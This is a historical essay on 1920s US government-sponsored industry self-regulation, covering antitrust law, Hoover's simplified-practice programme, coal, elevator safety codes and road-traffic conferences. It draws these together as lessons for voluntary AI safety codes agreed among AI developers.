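# Government-sponsored industry self-regulation in the United States in the 1920s and its lessons for AI safety codes

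## Why did the United States government encourage competitors to cooperate in the 1920s?

Under government-sponsored industry self-regulation in the 1920s, United States federal agencies encouraged competing firms to meet, agree on common rules for their industry and follow them without being legally required to. The Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency that polices business competition, held trade practice conferences where members of an industry adopted rules of conduct for the Commission to review. The Department of Commerce, which Herbert Hoover headed from 1921 to 1928, worked through industry bodies to spread product standards, business statistics and codes of ethics. In 1933, during the Great Depression, Congress gave industry codes the force of law.

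AI developers today could agree on an AI safety code, meaning a set of common rules on testing, security, disclosure or release, and ask a federal agency to approve it. Like the companies of the 1920s, they would be competitors making an agreement, and American law has restricted such agreements since 1890.

### What the antitrust laws forbade

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the oldest federal antitrust law. Its first section forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations, and its second forbids monopolizing that trade. The Justice Department could prosecute violations as crimes or ask a court to break up a combination, and anyone injured by a violation could sue for three times the damage.

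Read literally, the first section of the Sherman Act would outlaw much ordinary business, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. In 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil, it announced the rule of reason, under which the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints. A court applying the rule weighs the harm a restraint does to competition against its benefits. In 1918 the Court applied it to the Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange whose members had agreed that overnight they would buy grain in transit only at the day's closing price. Justice Louis Brandeis asked whether the agreement merely regulated competition, and perhaps promoted it, or suppressed it, and the Court upheld the agreement.

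Courts were stricter about plain price-fixing. In 1898 William Howard Taft, then an appellate judge, ruled against iron-pipe makers who had rigged their bids, and held that reasonable prices would be no defence. The Supreme Court held the same in a 1927 case against makers of bathroom pottery. Lawyers call such conduct illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns it without considering whether it was reasonable.

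Congress added two statutes in 1914. The Clayton Act forbade price discrimination, contracts that kept a buyer from dealing with the seller's rivals, purchases of a competitor's stock, and certain other practices where they might substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission Act created the Commission and, in section 5, forbade "unfair methods of competition" without defining them. Winerman and Kovacic (2010), in *Outpost Years for a Start-Up Agency*, observe that the phrase was vague enough for reformers with quite different aims to hope the new agency would pursue theirs. In 1920 the Supreme Court confined section 5 to conduct that people already regarded as immoral, because of deception, bad faith, fraud or oppression, or as contrary to public policy, because it dangerously hindered competition. The Commission could order a firm to stop but could not fine it. If the firm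 ignored the order, a court could order it to obey, and the firm risked punishment only if it defied the court too.

A firm acting alone could change its grades, credit terms or advertising with little antitrust risk. If it agreed with its rivals to make the same change, it had entered a combination, and it might have to defend a lawsuit to learn whether that combination was reasonable. The agreement did not have to be explicit. In December 1921 the Supreme Court condemned an association of hardwood-lumber makers whose members exchanged detailed business reports. According to Polsky and Tkacheva's *Legacies Versus Politics* (2002), the members had reached no explicit agreement on prices or output.

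An official's approval did not protect an industry from legal action either. Edward Hurley, a businessman and one of the first commissioners, wrote as chairman to the printers' association United Typothetae and approved its plan for uniform cost accounting and information sharing without consulting his colleagues. The printers relied on the letter from then on, but according to Winerman and Kovacic, the Commission later disavowed it, brought a complaint against the association, and in 1923 ordered it to stop issuing average cost figures with suggestions for turning them into selling prices.

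### Trade associations and the war

The printers and the lumber makers had each formed a trade association, a body through which firms in one industry pursue common interests. By the 1920s almost every American industry had one, with officers, a paid staff and an annual convention. An association might collect statistics, lobby Congress, arbitrate disputes or teach its members bookkeeping. It might also give members a convenient way to agree on prices.

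People had argued for cooperation among competitors before Hoover took office. Before joining the Supreme Court, Louis Brandeis wanted small firms to pool information so that they could match the knowledge of large competitors, and he urged the Federal Trade Commission to promote uniform cost accounting for the same reason. The lawyer Arthur Jerome Eddy went further in his book *The New Competition*, proposing that rivals disclose the prices they had charged, give up secret rebates and stop selling below cost.

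Eddy's proposals rested on a theory of "ruinous competition". A firm with an expensive plant would rather sell at any price above the cost of making one more unit than let the plant stand idle. If all its rivals do the same, prices fall to that level and no firm recovers the cost of its plant. Many economists before the war thought this was a general problem in modern industry. By the 1920s, economists were coming to agree that it affected only a few industries, as Winerman and Kovacic note, citing the legal historian Herbert Hovenkamp, but businessmen still believed it affected their own.

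When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government had a new reason to encourage competitors to cooperate. It needed steel, cloth and food in quantities that no department knew how to order. It virtually suspended antitrust enforcement until the armistice of November 1918, and the War Industries Board, under the financier Bernard Baruch, dealt with industries largely through committees of their own members. Trade associations often supplied those committees. Hoover ran the Food Administration in a similar way. Firms found that they could meet their rivals, exchange figures and sell at agreed prices with government approval, and after the war some of them campaigned briefly to weaken the Sherman Act.

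Historians disagree about how much of the wartime experiment survived. Hart (1998), in *Herbert Hoover's Last Laugh*, treats the War Industries Board as both a model for Hoover's later programme and a source of its staff. Kirat and Marty argue that the war strengthened the case for managed competition, which they describe as scientific management extended from the single firm to the whole economy. Polsky and Tkacheva are sceptical. They point out that the government abolished the Board in January 1919 and had closed most of the other wartime agencies by early 1920, and that the Republicans who won the 1920 election associated the whole experiment with their Democratic opponents. Fewer trade associations formed between 1920 and 1924 than in the five years before or the five years after, which weakens the case for unbroken continuity from mobilization to Hoover. But they also record that some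 of the Board's staff moved to Commerce, and that two of its veterans, Arch Shaw and Robert Brookings, helped Hoover reorganize the department. The war seems to have left behind people and habits more than institutions, and those people needed a new sponsor.

### Hoover's associative state

Hoover, a mining engineer famous for organizing food relief for Belgium, took over a Commerce Department that Hart calls a hodgepodge of disconnected bureaus. He wanted to make it the centre of a new relationship between government and business, in which government would promote and guide voluntary cooperation among private groups instead of commanding them. Scholars now call this relationship the associative state, a name the historian Ellis Hawley gave it in an influential 1974 article.

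Cooperation was meant to remedy waste, a word Hoover used very broadly to include idle machinery, needless product varieties, strikes, unemployment, destructive competition and the swings of the business cycle. Hart explains how Hoover thought cooperation could reduce those swings. A manufacturer who hears bad news cuts production and prices, others see this and do the same, and together they cause the slump that each of them feared. Hoover believed that if manufacturers had reliable figures on output, stocks and sales across the industry, they would recognize this as panic and keep production and prices steady out of self-interest. Large companies could gather such figures themselves, but small ones needed an association or the government to do it.

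Hoover insisted that economic cooperation was not a step toward socialism. In his 1922 book *American Individualism*, he described it as self-interest blended with a sense of service, since the members of cooperating groups still wanted to sell for more, buy for less or make their income more secure. He saw it as a way to reduce the waste of reckless competition while preserving private initiative.

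Hoover argued most fully against doing the same work by statute in a speech of May 7, 1924, which he excerpted at length in his memoirs. He said that as population and technology grow, people come into conflict in more ways and need more rules. Legislatures supply them, but he thought legislation was clumsy, adapted badly to changing conditions and often replaced old abuses with new ones. In his view, legislatures acted anyway because business had failed to correct itself and the public had lost patience, so industries could avoid legislation by setting standards first. He distinguished ordinary honesty, which he thought was each person's own responsibility, from matters such as trade customs, where an individual cannot act well until the whole group has agreed on what that requires.

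Hoover saw two practical difficulties with industry standards. Somebody had to set them and keep them up to date with technology, which the trade associations could do. Somebody also had to enforce them, because he expected a small minority to always refuse to comply and to push decent competitors into the same bad practices. That explains why voluntary rules fail, but Hoover's remedy was voluntary enforcement by the associations, which hardly addresses the problem. An association had few ways to discipline a cheat, and the strongest, blacklisting, was legally risky. In 1914 the Supreme Court had condemned retail lumber dealers for circulating a blacklist of wholesalers who sold directly to the dealers' customers. In *The Memoirs of Herbert Hoover*, Hoover (1952) concedes that the codes of ethics his department promoted "did not squelch the crooks", though he thought they made life less agreeable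 for them.

Supporters of the associative state distrusted force and chose their methods accordingly. Hawley, quoted in Vinsel's *Virtue via Association*, listed these methods as "promotional conferences, expert inquiries, and cooperating committees", and contrasted them with public enterprise, legal coercion and arbitrary controls. Officials would convene an industry, supply facts and technical help, and publicize the outcome, while the associations would remain private.

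Hoover also rejected compulsion by business itself. He opposed giving associations any state power over their members, and he disliked the German cartels, in which rivals openly divided markets and set prices. In his memoirs, he credited the antitrust laws with keeping American firms under pressure to improve their methods and cut their costs, while European plants, sheltered by cartels, fell behind. He wrote these chapters between 1933 and 1936, after he had lost the presidency. His successor's supporters were then describing the compulsory codes of 1933 as an extension of Hoover's ideas, so he had reason to stress the difference. But he had already argued for voluntary cooperation in the 1924 speech, so he did not invent the argument in hindsight. He never drew a clear line between cooperation that steadied an industry and cooperation that raised its prices. By his account, a survey of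 trade associations that his department published in 1923 found that many of their activities were constructive and that some concealed organized abuse.

### Three agencies with three aims

Commerce could encourage an agreement among competitors, but it could not make the agreement lawful. Two other agencies had a say in that.

The Justice Department enforced the Sherman Act and treated trade associations as potential violators. Harry Daugherty, Attorney General from 1921 to 1924, brought a series of cases against associations that circulated prices, over Hoover's objections. Hoover later recalled that the department regarded all association activity as leading to crime, and that its lawsuits scared honest firms away from useful work. Daugherty also had political reasons to be firm. Critics in Congress and the press accused him of going easy on price-fixers, and in late 1922 a House committee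 held hearings on whether to impeach him.

The Federal Trade Commission stood between the other two. Its concern was whether firms competed fairly. Like Justice, it could bring cases, but it could also investigate a whole industry and publish a report. The two agencies shared enforcement of the Clayton Act, and the Commission complained when Justice neglected the cases it referred. In 1924 the Commission had only 309 employees, ninety of them lawyers, and Winerman and Kovacic judge that it attempted far more litigation than such a staff could handle. It therefore had a reason to encourage cooperation that had little to do with Hoover's philosophy, because it did not have to sue firms that gave up a practice voluntarily. From 1919 it had invited industries to condemn their own bad practices at meetings it then called trade practice submittals.

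Hoover tried to win over Justice and the Commission by sending them a memorandum on what associations might safely do and submitting draft codes of ethics to both. For three years he made little headway with Justice. Polsky and Tkacheva attribute the change that followed to luck and party politics. Scandal forced Daugherty out in 1924, and the next Attorney General, Harlan Fiske Stone, was willing to help Hoover obtain a clearer ruling from the courts. A divided Congress kept blocking President Calvin Coolidge's legislative programme, and he found that Hoover's well-publicized conferences at least gave business voters the appearance of action. Their account explains the timing better than the appeal of Hoover's ideas does, since he had been promoting them since 1921. It does not explain why the policy took the form of associations and codes, which came from Hoover and like-minded officials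 elsewhere in the government.

### Gaskill and Thompson

One of those officials, Nelson Gaskill, was a New Jersey lawyer who served on the Commission from 1920 to 1925. He corresponded with Hoover and gave trade associations his opinion on the legality of their plans, often at Hoover's request. He wanted Congress to let the Commission approve proposed agreements "at least temporarily and protectively", subject to review by the courts. Firms would then have known whether an agreement was allowed before they acted on it, which neither the Sherman Act nor a letter like Hurley's could offer.

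Gaskill opposed open price-fixing, and he drafted the unanimous order against the printers. But he believed that selling below cost was an unfair method of competition and that rivals should be free to agree not to do it. Advocates of such agreements often defined cost to include overheads and a fair return on investment, and under that definition a promise not to sell below cost comes close to a promise to keep prices up.

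Huston Thompson, a Colorado lawyer who had studied under Woodrow Wilson at Princeton, served on the Federal Trade Commission from 1918 to 1926 and was wary of cooperation between competitors. He conceded that many trade associations had a fine spirit. But he said of the open-price associations, whose members reported their prices or sales to one another, that he had "never found one that did not either fix prices" or cut production until it paralysed the market. His sample was hardly representative, since commissioners mostly saw associations that someone had complained about, but it came from years of investigations.

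The two men also disagreed about procedure. In February 1923 Gaskill persuaded the Commission to drop a deception case whenever the firm formally promised to stop the practice. Thompson agreed at first, to relieve a crowded docket, but by October he had changed his mind, and the Commission returned to issuing formal complaints.

The commissioners disagreed more deeply in a case about varnish. The Don-O-Lac Company had sold a product as "shellac" even though it contained little shellac. In 1924 a majority that included Gaskill revised the order against the firm, based partly on standards a large trade association had set two years earlier. The revised order let sellers call a diluted product a shellac "compound" and a still weaker one a "substitute". Thompson objected that nobody had presented evidence of what final customers understood "compound" to mean. The industry's members had agreed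 on the definition among themselves, and the Commission was about to apply it to people who had taken no part in the agreement.

Both men left before the argument was settled. Gaskill asked Hoover to help him win reappointment, but his home-state senator thought him "a trifle too hard on business", and in 1925 Coolidge gave the seat to William Humphrey, a former congressman. Humphrey's appointment gave the Commission a majority openly sympathetic to business, and over the next few years it greatly expanded its conferences with industry.

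## How did Hoover's Commerce Department get industries to standardize their products?

While the Federal Trade Commission debated how far to trust an industry's own rules, the Commerce Department promoted less contentious agreements on the sizes of bricks, beds and grinding wheels. Its main programme was simplified practice, in which an industry agreed to make fewer sizes and varieties of a product.

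The programme grew out of a study of waste in six industries by a commission of members of the Federated American Engineering Societies. Hoover, who was the federation's president in 1920, sat on the commission. According to Triebel (1939), in *The Department of Commerce Under Herbert Hoover 1921-1928*, the engineers blamed management for more than half of the waste they found and labour for about a quarter. Their estimates of waste ranged from 29 percent in the metal trades to more than 60 percent in men's clothing, and averaged about half. Officials later assumed that industry could avoid a third of this waste, applied that ratio to the country's entire industrial output of $60 billion, and calculated that $10 billion a year was being wasted avoidably. Six industries were a weak basis for that figure, but it was good publicity. In the spring of 1921 Hoover asked Congress for a few hundred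 thousand dollars for the campaign, and by his account Congress gave him double. That November the department opened a Division of Simplified Practice in the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement and testing laboratory.

### From request to recommendation

A project began with a request from an industry. Under the division's rules, set out in the Bureau of Standards' *Simplified Practice, Its Purpose and Application* (1934), its staff did not start projects or help write the lists of sizes. Manufacturers, distributors and users could apply, though most requests came from manufacturers through their trade associations. Some requests were prompted, and Triebel describes a regular procedure in which somebody first encouraged a member of the industry to ask Hoover for a conference.

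An industry committee then surveyed the manufacturers. It asked how many of each size they had made in each of several past years and how they expected demand to change. It also asked which items were certainly, probably or possibly worth dropping, and which ones sold in small numbers but served a special purpose. The answers often showed that about 80 percent of the business came from about 20 percent of the varieties.

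The committee took these results to a general conference of makers, distributors and users. Its chairman drew up the invitations, and the division could add names to balance the groups. The conference usually adopted a list of sizes that it expected to meet all normal demand.

That vote was not binding. The division mailed the list to the rest of the industry with an acceptance form, and a firm that signed adopted the listed sizes as its standard practice in making, selling or buying the product. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Commercial Standards Monthly* (1930), the department would endorse and publish a list only after it had acceptances from at least 80 percent of the manufacturers, distributors and users concerned, measured by volume. A few large companies could therefore get a list approved even if many small ones disliked it. By 1934 the form had replaced the percentage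 with a requirement for enough volume to ensure the programme's initial success, and the department kept the right to withhold its endorsement.

The published list was called a Simplified Practice Recommendation. It was maintained by a standing committee of makers, distributors and users, usually with up to three members from each group. Usually once a year, the committee surveyed shipments to see how closely the industry was following the list, then reaffirmed or revised it. The department had no power to hold a signer to its promise. The form stated that firms would sometimes have to supply or buy other sizes, which would become special orders instead of regular stock. An article in the Bureau's monthly advised dealers in building materials to supply such sizes to customers who were willing to wait and to pay the cost of making them.

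Officials distinguished simplification, a commercial choice among sizes already on sale, from standardization, which was technical work to find the best design, quality or method. Automobile wheel makers simplified by going from eight sizes to three, while makers of bolts, nuts and pipes standardized by agreeing on a common screw thread. Hoover recalled that each manufacturer had previously used its own thread, so customers had to return to the same manufacturer for replacements.

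Technical standards often required research, and industries could pay for scientists to work at the Bureau on problems that the industries and the Bureau's staff chose together. Hart counts 98 of these researchers from 48 industries in 1929. The researchers had to publish their results and could not patent them.

In October 1927 the department created a separate unit for voluntary standards of grade, quality and measurement. It published these "commercial standards" once 65 percent of an industry, by volume of production, had accepted them. Under one such standard, dress pattern companies agreed to measure the hips 7 inches below the waist. They had been measuring anywhere from 5 to 9 inches below it, so a customer could not rely on the same size from two companies.

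### Paving brick

Paving-brick makers were the first to use the programme. Stanley Knisely, assistant secretary of their national association, told the story in the January 1930 issue of the Bureau's monthly. In the summer of 1921 a representative of the association visited Hoover to ask how an industry should simplify its products. Hoover asked how many sizes and styles of brick its members made, and the representative guessed 15 or possibly 20. The association then asked every manufacturer what it had shipped between 1911 and 1920, and counted 66. Some bricks had lugs, bulged ends or bevelled edges. Some differed in size by only an eighth of an inch, which Knisely thought made no discoverable difference to how long a street lasted.

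On November 15, 1921, the manufacturers met distributors, highway engineers and federal, state and local highway officials at the Commerce Department. Accounts differ about what they decided. According to the 1934 circular, 11 of the 66 sizes made up more than 80 percent of sales, and the conference unanimously approved those 11. Knisely wrote that the conference cut the number of sizes to 21 and that a second meeting, in March 1922, cut it to 11.

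The sources also give different final figures. Triebel reprints a table by Ray Hudson, who became chief of the division in 1925, giving the number as 4. Knisely put it at 5 in 1930, and the Bureau's circular put it at 6 in 1934. An updated edition, the National Bureau of Standards' *Simplified Practice, Its Purpose and Application* (1935), still gives 6 sizes after the list's fourteenth annual review, in April 1935. These figures may all be right for their dates, because the committee could add sizes as well as remove them. At the 1935 review, it replaced some sizes with others after applying its 1924 formula to the previous year's shipments.

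### Adherence and savings

Simplification went further for hospital beds than for bricks. In 1925 bed makers and buyers reduced 33 lengths, 34 widths and 41 heights to one of each. Grinding wheels were harder to simplify because every new grinding machine might need its own wheel. A 1916 attempt had attracted little notice, and a committee appointed in 1920 studied production and sales records for five years before it asked the division for a conference. The resulting list covered six types of wheel and took effect for new production in January 1926. It cut the number of shapes from 414 to 144 and the number of possible sizes from 715,200 to 255,800.

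By the end of 1929 industries had completed 117 recommendations, and by the end of 1935 more than 160. The standing committees measured adherence as the share of an industry's output that matched its list. For 1928 they reported 91 percent for hospital beds and 89.54 percent for hollow building tile. Triebel cites an overall figure of 82 percent from the economist Robert Brady, but she describes it as the share of industries that were complying, not the share of output.

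These percentages overstate the programme's effectiveness. The lists consisted mostly of sizes that already sold well, so a high score required little change. The 11 brick sizes in the Bureau's account would have scored above 80 percent before any manufacturer dropped anything. A better sign of change is that by 1934, 6 sizes alone covered more than 75 percent of demand. Hart is more critical of the programme as a whole. He considers some of the industries trivial, such as hotel china, and finds that firms in others ignored the recommendations.

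The savings are even harder to determine. According to Hart, by 1928 the division was claiming $600 million in savings for a manufacturing sector worth $18 billion. In 1934 the Bureau of Standards put direct savings at an average of more than $250 million a year. It had added up figures from the industries themselves, but some industries had supplied none, and most of the others had counted only what manufacturers saved.

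Many firms did not know how much they had saved. In the division's survey of the grinding-wheel trade, one large manufacturer was sure the savings were considerable but doubted that any company could put a number on them. A machine shop estimated its savings at about 5 percent of the $300 it spent on wheels each year, or $15. The paving-brick association said taxpayers could save $2 million a year, but most or all of that depended on thinner bricks, and the figure assumed that every city and state would adopt them. Knisely argued that simplification had led engineers to ask how thick a brick needed to be. In 1926 the federal Bureau of Public Roads found that bricks 2½ inches thick were good enough for heavy traffic, where 4 inches had been usual.

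The evidence is better for smaller, practical gains. One user of grinding wheels reported waiting 30 days or less for an order that had once taken 60 to 90. A distributor had not reduced the money tied up in its stock, but it now held more of the wheels that sold quickly. Simplification probably saved money in many trades, though nobody knows how much.

### Why firms complied

Each extra size cost a brickmaker money. The die that shaped the brick cost $50, and changing it stopped the machine for two hours. Odd sizes filled storage yards, so a plant might have to shut down for lack of space and then, later in the paving season, run short of the sizes customers wanted.

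A firm could have dropped its slow sellers on its own, but its salesmen, who often earned more when they sold more, wanted to give customers whatever they asked for. If one company added a size to win orders, its competitors usually copied it rather than risk losing those orders, and soon the whole industry was making a size that few people needed. When most of its rivals had signed the same list, a firm could more safely refuse to make other sizes, and it could tell customers that everybody stocked the standard size.

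The agreement on brick sizes was largely self-enforcing because a manufacturer who broke it to make an unusual brick had to bear the cost, while the others kept saving money with the standard sizes. Firms of very different sizes signed up to such agreements. The 20 manufacturers that accepted the grinding-wheel list ranged from one with at least $25,000 of capital to four with $1 million or more.

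Customers gave manufacturers another reason to comply. Public engineers bought most paving brick, and federal, state and local highway officials had attended the conference that approved the list. The federal government was the country's largest buyer of manufactured goods, and the department wrote standard purchasing specifications that called for the simplified sizes. By 1925 these specifications covered more than 300 groups of products, and many states, public institutions and private companies had begun to use them. Manufacturers that wanted this business had to make the listed sizes, whether or not they had signed anything.

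Firms that sold related products also benefited. One maker of grinding machines redesigned them to take standard wheels. It expected to save little, but its customers could keep a single stock of wheels for several makes of machine.

Trade associations could also help members reduce costs by teaching them to measure those costs in the same way. In 1921, the year of the brick conference, the National Paving Brick Manufacturers Association published its *System of uniform cost finding for paving brick manufacturers*. If two plants classify fuel, labour and repairs differently, their owners learn little by comparing totals. Once they use the same categories, an owner whose fuel costs are unusually high can see that something is wrong with the kiln. The political scientist Gerald Berk and the sociologist Marc Schneiberg, in *Varieties in Capitalism, Varieties of Association* (2005), offer evidence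 that some associations of the period improved their members' performance through shared cost accounting and comparison. Their work suggests that competitors did not compare costs only to raise prices, although the printers' case shows how easily an association could go from averaging costs to suggesting prices.

### Less choice and easier collusion

Some people feared that the government would make everything look alike. When the department invited makers of women's ready-to-wear clothing to a conference, critics accused it of trying to crush personal taste. Officials replied that they mainly wanted standard sizes and had no interest in style. The programme as a whole left style to the makers and concentrated on goods such as steel bars and paving brick, where few buyers valued variety for its own sake. In its circular, the Bureau gave the example of typewriters and asked who would want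 a different keyboard on each one.

A list could also discourage invention, because a new design might not match any of the approved sizes. The Bureau advised new industries to wait to standardize until inventors had experimented and users had shown what they wanted. For older industries, it relied on the annual reviews, which were a reasonable safeguard but worked better against outdated lists than against lists that kept new products from getting their first customers.

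The risk of collusion was more serious. Competitors who want to fix prices must agree on a price for every variety and notice when somebody cheats. Both are easier with 6 kinds of brick than with 66. With fewer kinds, a manufacturer finds it harder to disguise a price cut as a difference in the product.

Hoover denied that his waste campaign weakened competition, writing in reports to Congress in the mid-1920s that it made competition healthier and protected small firms. He had a good case for some products. A common screw thread, for example, freed customers from dependence on the original manufacturer, so more companies could compete for the same order. But uniformity helps sellers monitor one another as well as helping buyers compare prices, and which effect is stronger depends on the industry. Having buyers at the conferences offered some protection during the meetings, but the manufacturers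 usually met among themselves beforehand to prepare their proposal.

The Bureau conceded that a manufacturer might keep part of the savings from simplification for a time, but it counted on competition to pass the rest on to consumers through lower prices or better quality. If simplification made it easier to fix prices, consumers might get fewer sizes to choose from, with little improvement in price or quality.

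### Construction and coal

Voluntary cooperation did less for industries whose problems went beyond their products. Builders, for example, were busy in summer and laid off men in winter. A committee that Hoover appointed in June 1923 urged them to spread the work over the year, and in 1926 he reported that average monthly variation had fallen from 11.4 to 8.2 percent in five years. But that period began about two years before he appointed the committee, so its advice cannot explain the whole decline. Hoover relied partly on an industry body, the American Construction Council, which was largely ineffective even before the crash of 1929, according to the conference paper *Ideology, Strategy, and 'Self-Regulation' in the 1920s Construction Industry*.

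The bituminous, or soft, coal industry was in much deeper trouble. Mine owners had expanded during the war, and capacity kept growing until 1923 even though oil, natural gas and more efficient power stations were reducing demand for coal. *Secretary Hoover and the Bituminous Coal Problem, 1921-1928* (Hawley, 1968) cites an estimate that the industry had about 24 percent more capacity than it needed even in its busiest season. Prices fell below cost, and miners worked too irregularly to earn a decent living.

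The National Coal Association had already tried sharing information through a voluntary statistical programme after the war, but its members showed little enthusiasm, and it gave up the programme when the government began to prosecute similar exchanges in the lumber industry. Labour relations were also poor. The miners' union struck nationally in 1919 and 1922 and threatened to strike again in 1924. During the 1922 strike Hoover organized a voluntary limit on the price of coal from mines that were still working. The emergency continued, and in September Congress created the office of Federal Fuel Distributor to deal with it.

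Hawley describes the episode as a clash between Hoover's philosophy and the structure, attitudes and positions of the coal industry. The structure alone would have made voluntary agreement difficult. A brickmaker who dropped an unpopular size saved money and stayed in business, but in coal some mines had to close for good, and no owner wanted to close his own so that his rivals could charge more. Owners also had a reason to keep their mines open, because each long strike created a shortage, and the surviving mines sold at high prices for some months afterwards.

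Hoover seems to have recognized that persuasion would not be enough. By his own account, he urged the federal Coal Commission of 1922–23 to recommend a temporary tax on every ton of coal, which the government would match. The money would buy out the surplus high-cost mines and support the miners who lost their jobs. The plan was far from the voluntary cooperation he recommended elsewhere, and the commission rejected it. President Coolidge preferred to let the industry adjust by itself.

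The mine owners were also too divided to act together. Hawley quotes the union's leader, John L. Lewis, who told a Senate committee in 1928 that they were "greatly confused and badly disorganized" and that none of them would speak for the industry. Lewis was their opponent, but the industry's history supports him. Graebner (1974) recounts in *Great Expectations* that coal companies tried associations, mergers and appeals for government permission to cooperate between 1890 and 1917, but repeatedly failed to control output or prices. Graebner partly blames an overzealous Justice Department, but mainly blames the industry's basic economics.

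## How did voluntary cooperation fare in industrial safety, road traffic, aviation and radio?

In the 1920s Hoover's department helped to write rules about hazards in machinery, road traffic, aircraft and radio. These rules tested voluntary cooperation harder than simplified practice did. A brickmaker who went back to odd sizes mostly hurt his own business, but a carmaker who fitted glaring headlights, or a radio station that strayed onto a rival's wavelength, harmed other people and might face no consequences. For the same reason, the hazard rules come closer to what an AI safety code would have to achieve.

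### Elevators

Tall buildings with fast elevators spread through American cities from about 1900. People fell down open shafts, and moving cars crushed passengers stepping in or out. San Francisco, Boston and New York introduced the first local regulations between 1911 and 1914, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' history *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*. In 1915 California's Industrial Accident Commission began drafting statewide orders, with elevator subcommittees in San Francisco and Los Angeles (Elevator World, *California's Elevator Safety Orders, 1915-1918*). A manufacturer selling nationwide might have to meet different rules in each place.

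The manufacturers' association wrote the industry's first rules, and the mechanical engineers' society published its own code in 1917. During the war the Bureau of Standards compiled another for navy yards, arsenals and explosives plants, starting from existing state and city regulations and adding suggestions from manufacturers and safety engineers. The Bureau finished that code in the spring of 1918 and then set out to adapt it for general use. In 1921 the engineers' society issued a new 25-page code, which ASME's *Heavy Lifting* describes as covering switches, door locks and speed.

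The second edition, in 1925, came out under the American Engineering Standards Committee, a clearing house that engineering societies and federal departments had set up at the end of the war. The committee chose sponsoring organizations, which assembled a drafting group from the interests concerned, and then decided whether to approve the group's code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Safety Code for Mechanical Power-Transmission Apparatus* (1924) dealt with the belts and shafts that drove factory machines. Its sponsors were an insurers' bureau, the association of state accident boards and the mechanical engineers. None was a trade association, and the Labor Department printed the code at public expense.

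Insurers and state boards took part because nearly every state had passed a workers' compensation law by 1920. These laws made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and most employers bought insurance to cover the cost. An insurer that persuaded a factory to guard its machines had fewer claims to pay. Manufacturers cooperated because a single code would let them sell one design everywhere. A former chief elevator inspector of Ohio, quoted in ASME's *Safety Codes and Standards*, makes the same point about modern codes, saying that an elevator built in Ohio should be fit to sell in Ontario.

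The code had no legal force of its own, but its drafters expected public officials to apply it. The 1931 edition advised any "enforcing authority" to consult the code committee about requests for exceptions, so that officials in different places would interpret the rules the same way, according to an excerpt quoted by GlobalSpec, a seller of technical standards. In 1937 the committee added a manual for inspectors. An insurance engineer chaired the group that wrote it, an engineer from the Bureau of Standards was the group's secretary, and the president of an elevator company was a member, according to Elevator World's *The First Elevator Inspectors' Manual*.

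States and cities could adopt the elevator code whenever they chose, and some took a long time. Washington State Legislature's *National Elevator Codes and Supplements Adopted* lists which edition applies to each elevator by installation date, and its first entry for elevators begins on December 30, 1967.

The committee could also revise the code much faster than a legislature could revise a statute. It published four editions between 1921 and 1937. While the Empire State Building was going up, its owners risked having nearly unusable top floors unless the elevators could run at full speed. By the engineering society's account, committee members and others found a way to allow full speed in time for the opening in 1931. The society was describing its own success, and the episode also shows how much commercial pressure a safety committee could face. The code is still in use and now runs to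 more than 350 pages. Its long life is good evidence that manufacturers, insurers and inspectors found it useful, but we can't infer from it how many accidents the early editions prevented.

### Road traffic

Street and highway accidents killed 22,600 Americans and seriously injured 678,000 in 1923, according to the first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924). The toll had risen 80 percent in seven years, and about 85 percent of the accidents involved automobiles. Hoover chaired the conference, which met in Washington on December 15 and 16, 1924. Transportation History's *1924* (2021) puts attendance at more than 900. Nine national associations, including those of the carmakers, motorists, railways, street railways and insurers, helped organize and finance the conference. Eight committees had worked for six months beforehand, so the delegates could start with their proposals,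 and they adopted a common report unanimously.

The carmakers had good reason to want safer roads. Hoover told the delegates that the automobile could not reach its fullest development unless they reduced its terrors. But neither Hoover nor the associations wanted federal traffic laws. "We cannot regulate local traffic by Act of Congress," President Coolidge said in his address. The federal government would gather the best experience from around the country, and the states would decide whether to use it.

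The main obstacle was that every state and city had its own rules. To publicize the problem, Hoover's staff sent one car from New York to San Francisco and another in the opposite direction, and told each driver to obey the laws of his home state and city throughout. By Hoover's account, police arrested one driver 18 times and the other 22 times, and the two cars had 16 accidents between them.

A second conference, in March 1926, approved a model vehicle code for the states to enact. Its three acts covered vehicle registration and ownership, driver licensing, and the rules of the road. Hoover told this National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926) that the accident hazard was 25 to 30 percent lower in states with modern motor laws than in the others. He admitted that nobody could measure the laws' effect exactly because so many factors were at work. States that passed modern laws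 may also have had better roads and more police.

Hoover later claimed that practically every state and municipality rapidly adopted the traffic codes. *Uniform Traffic Laws*, the conference's own pamphlet from the early 1930s, counts only 34 states that had enacted the model code in whole or substantial part or had brought their laws into line with it. That was impressive for a document with no legal force. But fewer than half the states required drivers to pass an examination before receiving a licence, and the pamphlet describes the traffic rules of the time as chaotic.

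Traffic deaths reached 33,500 in 1931, and deaths per thousand cars were rising too. Motorists were driving many more miles than in 1923, so the risk per mile probably fell. Even so, the figures give little support to Hoover's belief that the toll would have been enormously greater without the conferences.

The conferences asked much less of manufacturers than of drivers. The *Report of the Committee on the Motor Vehicle (1924)* came from a group led by the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, with members from vehicle companies, taxi and truck fleets, insurers and the Bureau of Standards. The report attributed the vast majority of accidents to nonmechanical causes, but it also described faults in the cars. Many had the brake and accelerator pedals so close together that a driver could easily press both. Heavy door pillars blocked the view at about 45 degrees, the angle at which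 a driver usually first sees a vehicle coming from a side street. Some earlier cars had occasionally lost all braking power because oil leaked onto the brakes.

The committee saw no good design reason for the crowded pedals or the blind spots, and in its notes it called for "stringent measures" against the blind spots. But it formally recommended only that designers pay "due regard" to the driver's view. The full conference then listed most of the design changes as suggestions that it "urged" manufacturers to consider, and it urged them again in 1926 in much the same terms. It set no deadline and assigned nobody to check. By the early 1930s, according to the pamphlet, carmakers were making cars with better brakes, headlights and steering, and also with more speed and power.

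Headlights show why persuasion was not enough. A bright beam helps the driver using it but blinds oncoming drivers, so a buyer has little reason to pay for a lamp that protects others. Two engineering societies had developed a standard that balanced glare against visibility, and many states had adopted it in law or regulation. The standard required special lenses or mirrors and careful adjustment, and the committee conceded that the lamps on cheaper cars could not keep meeting it for long. Only one or two states had made a serious effort to enforce it.

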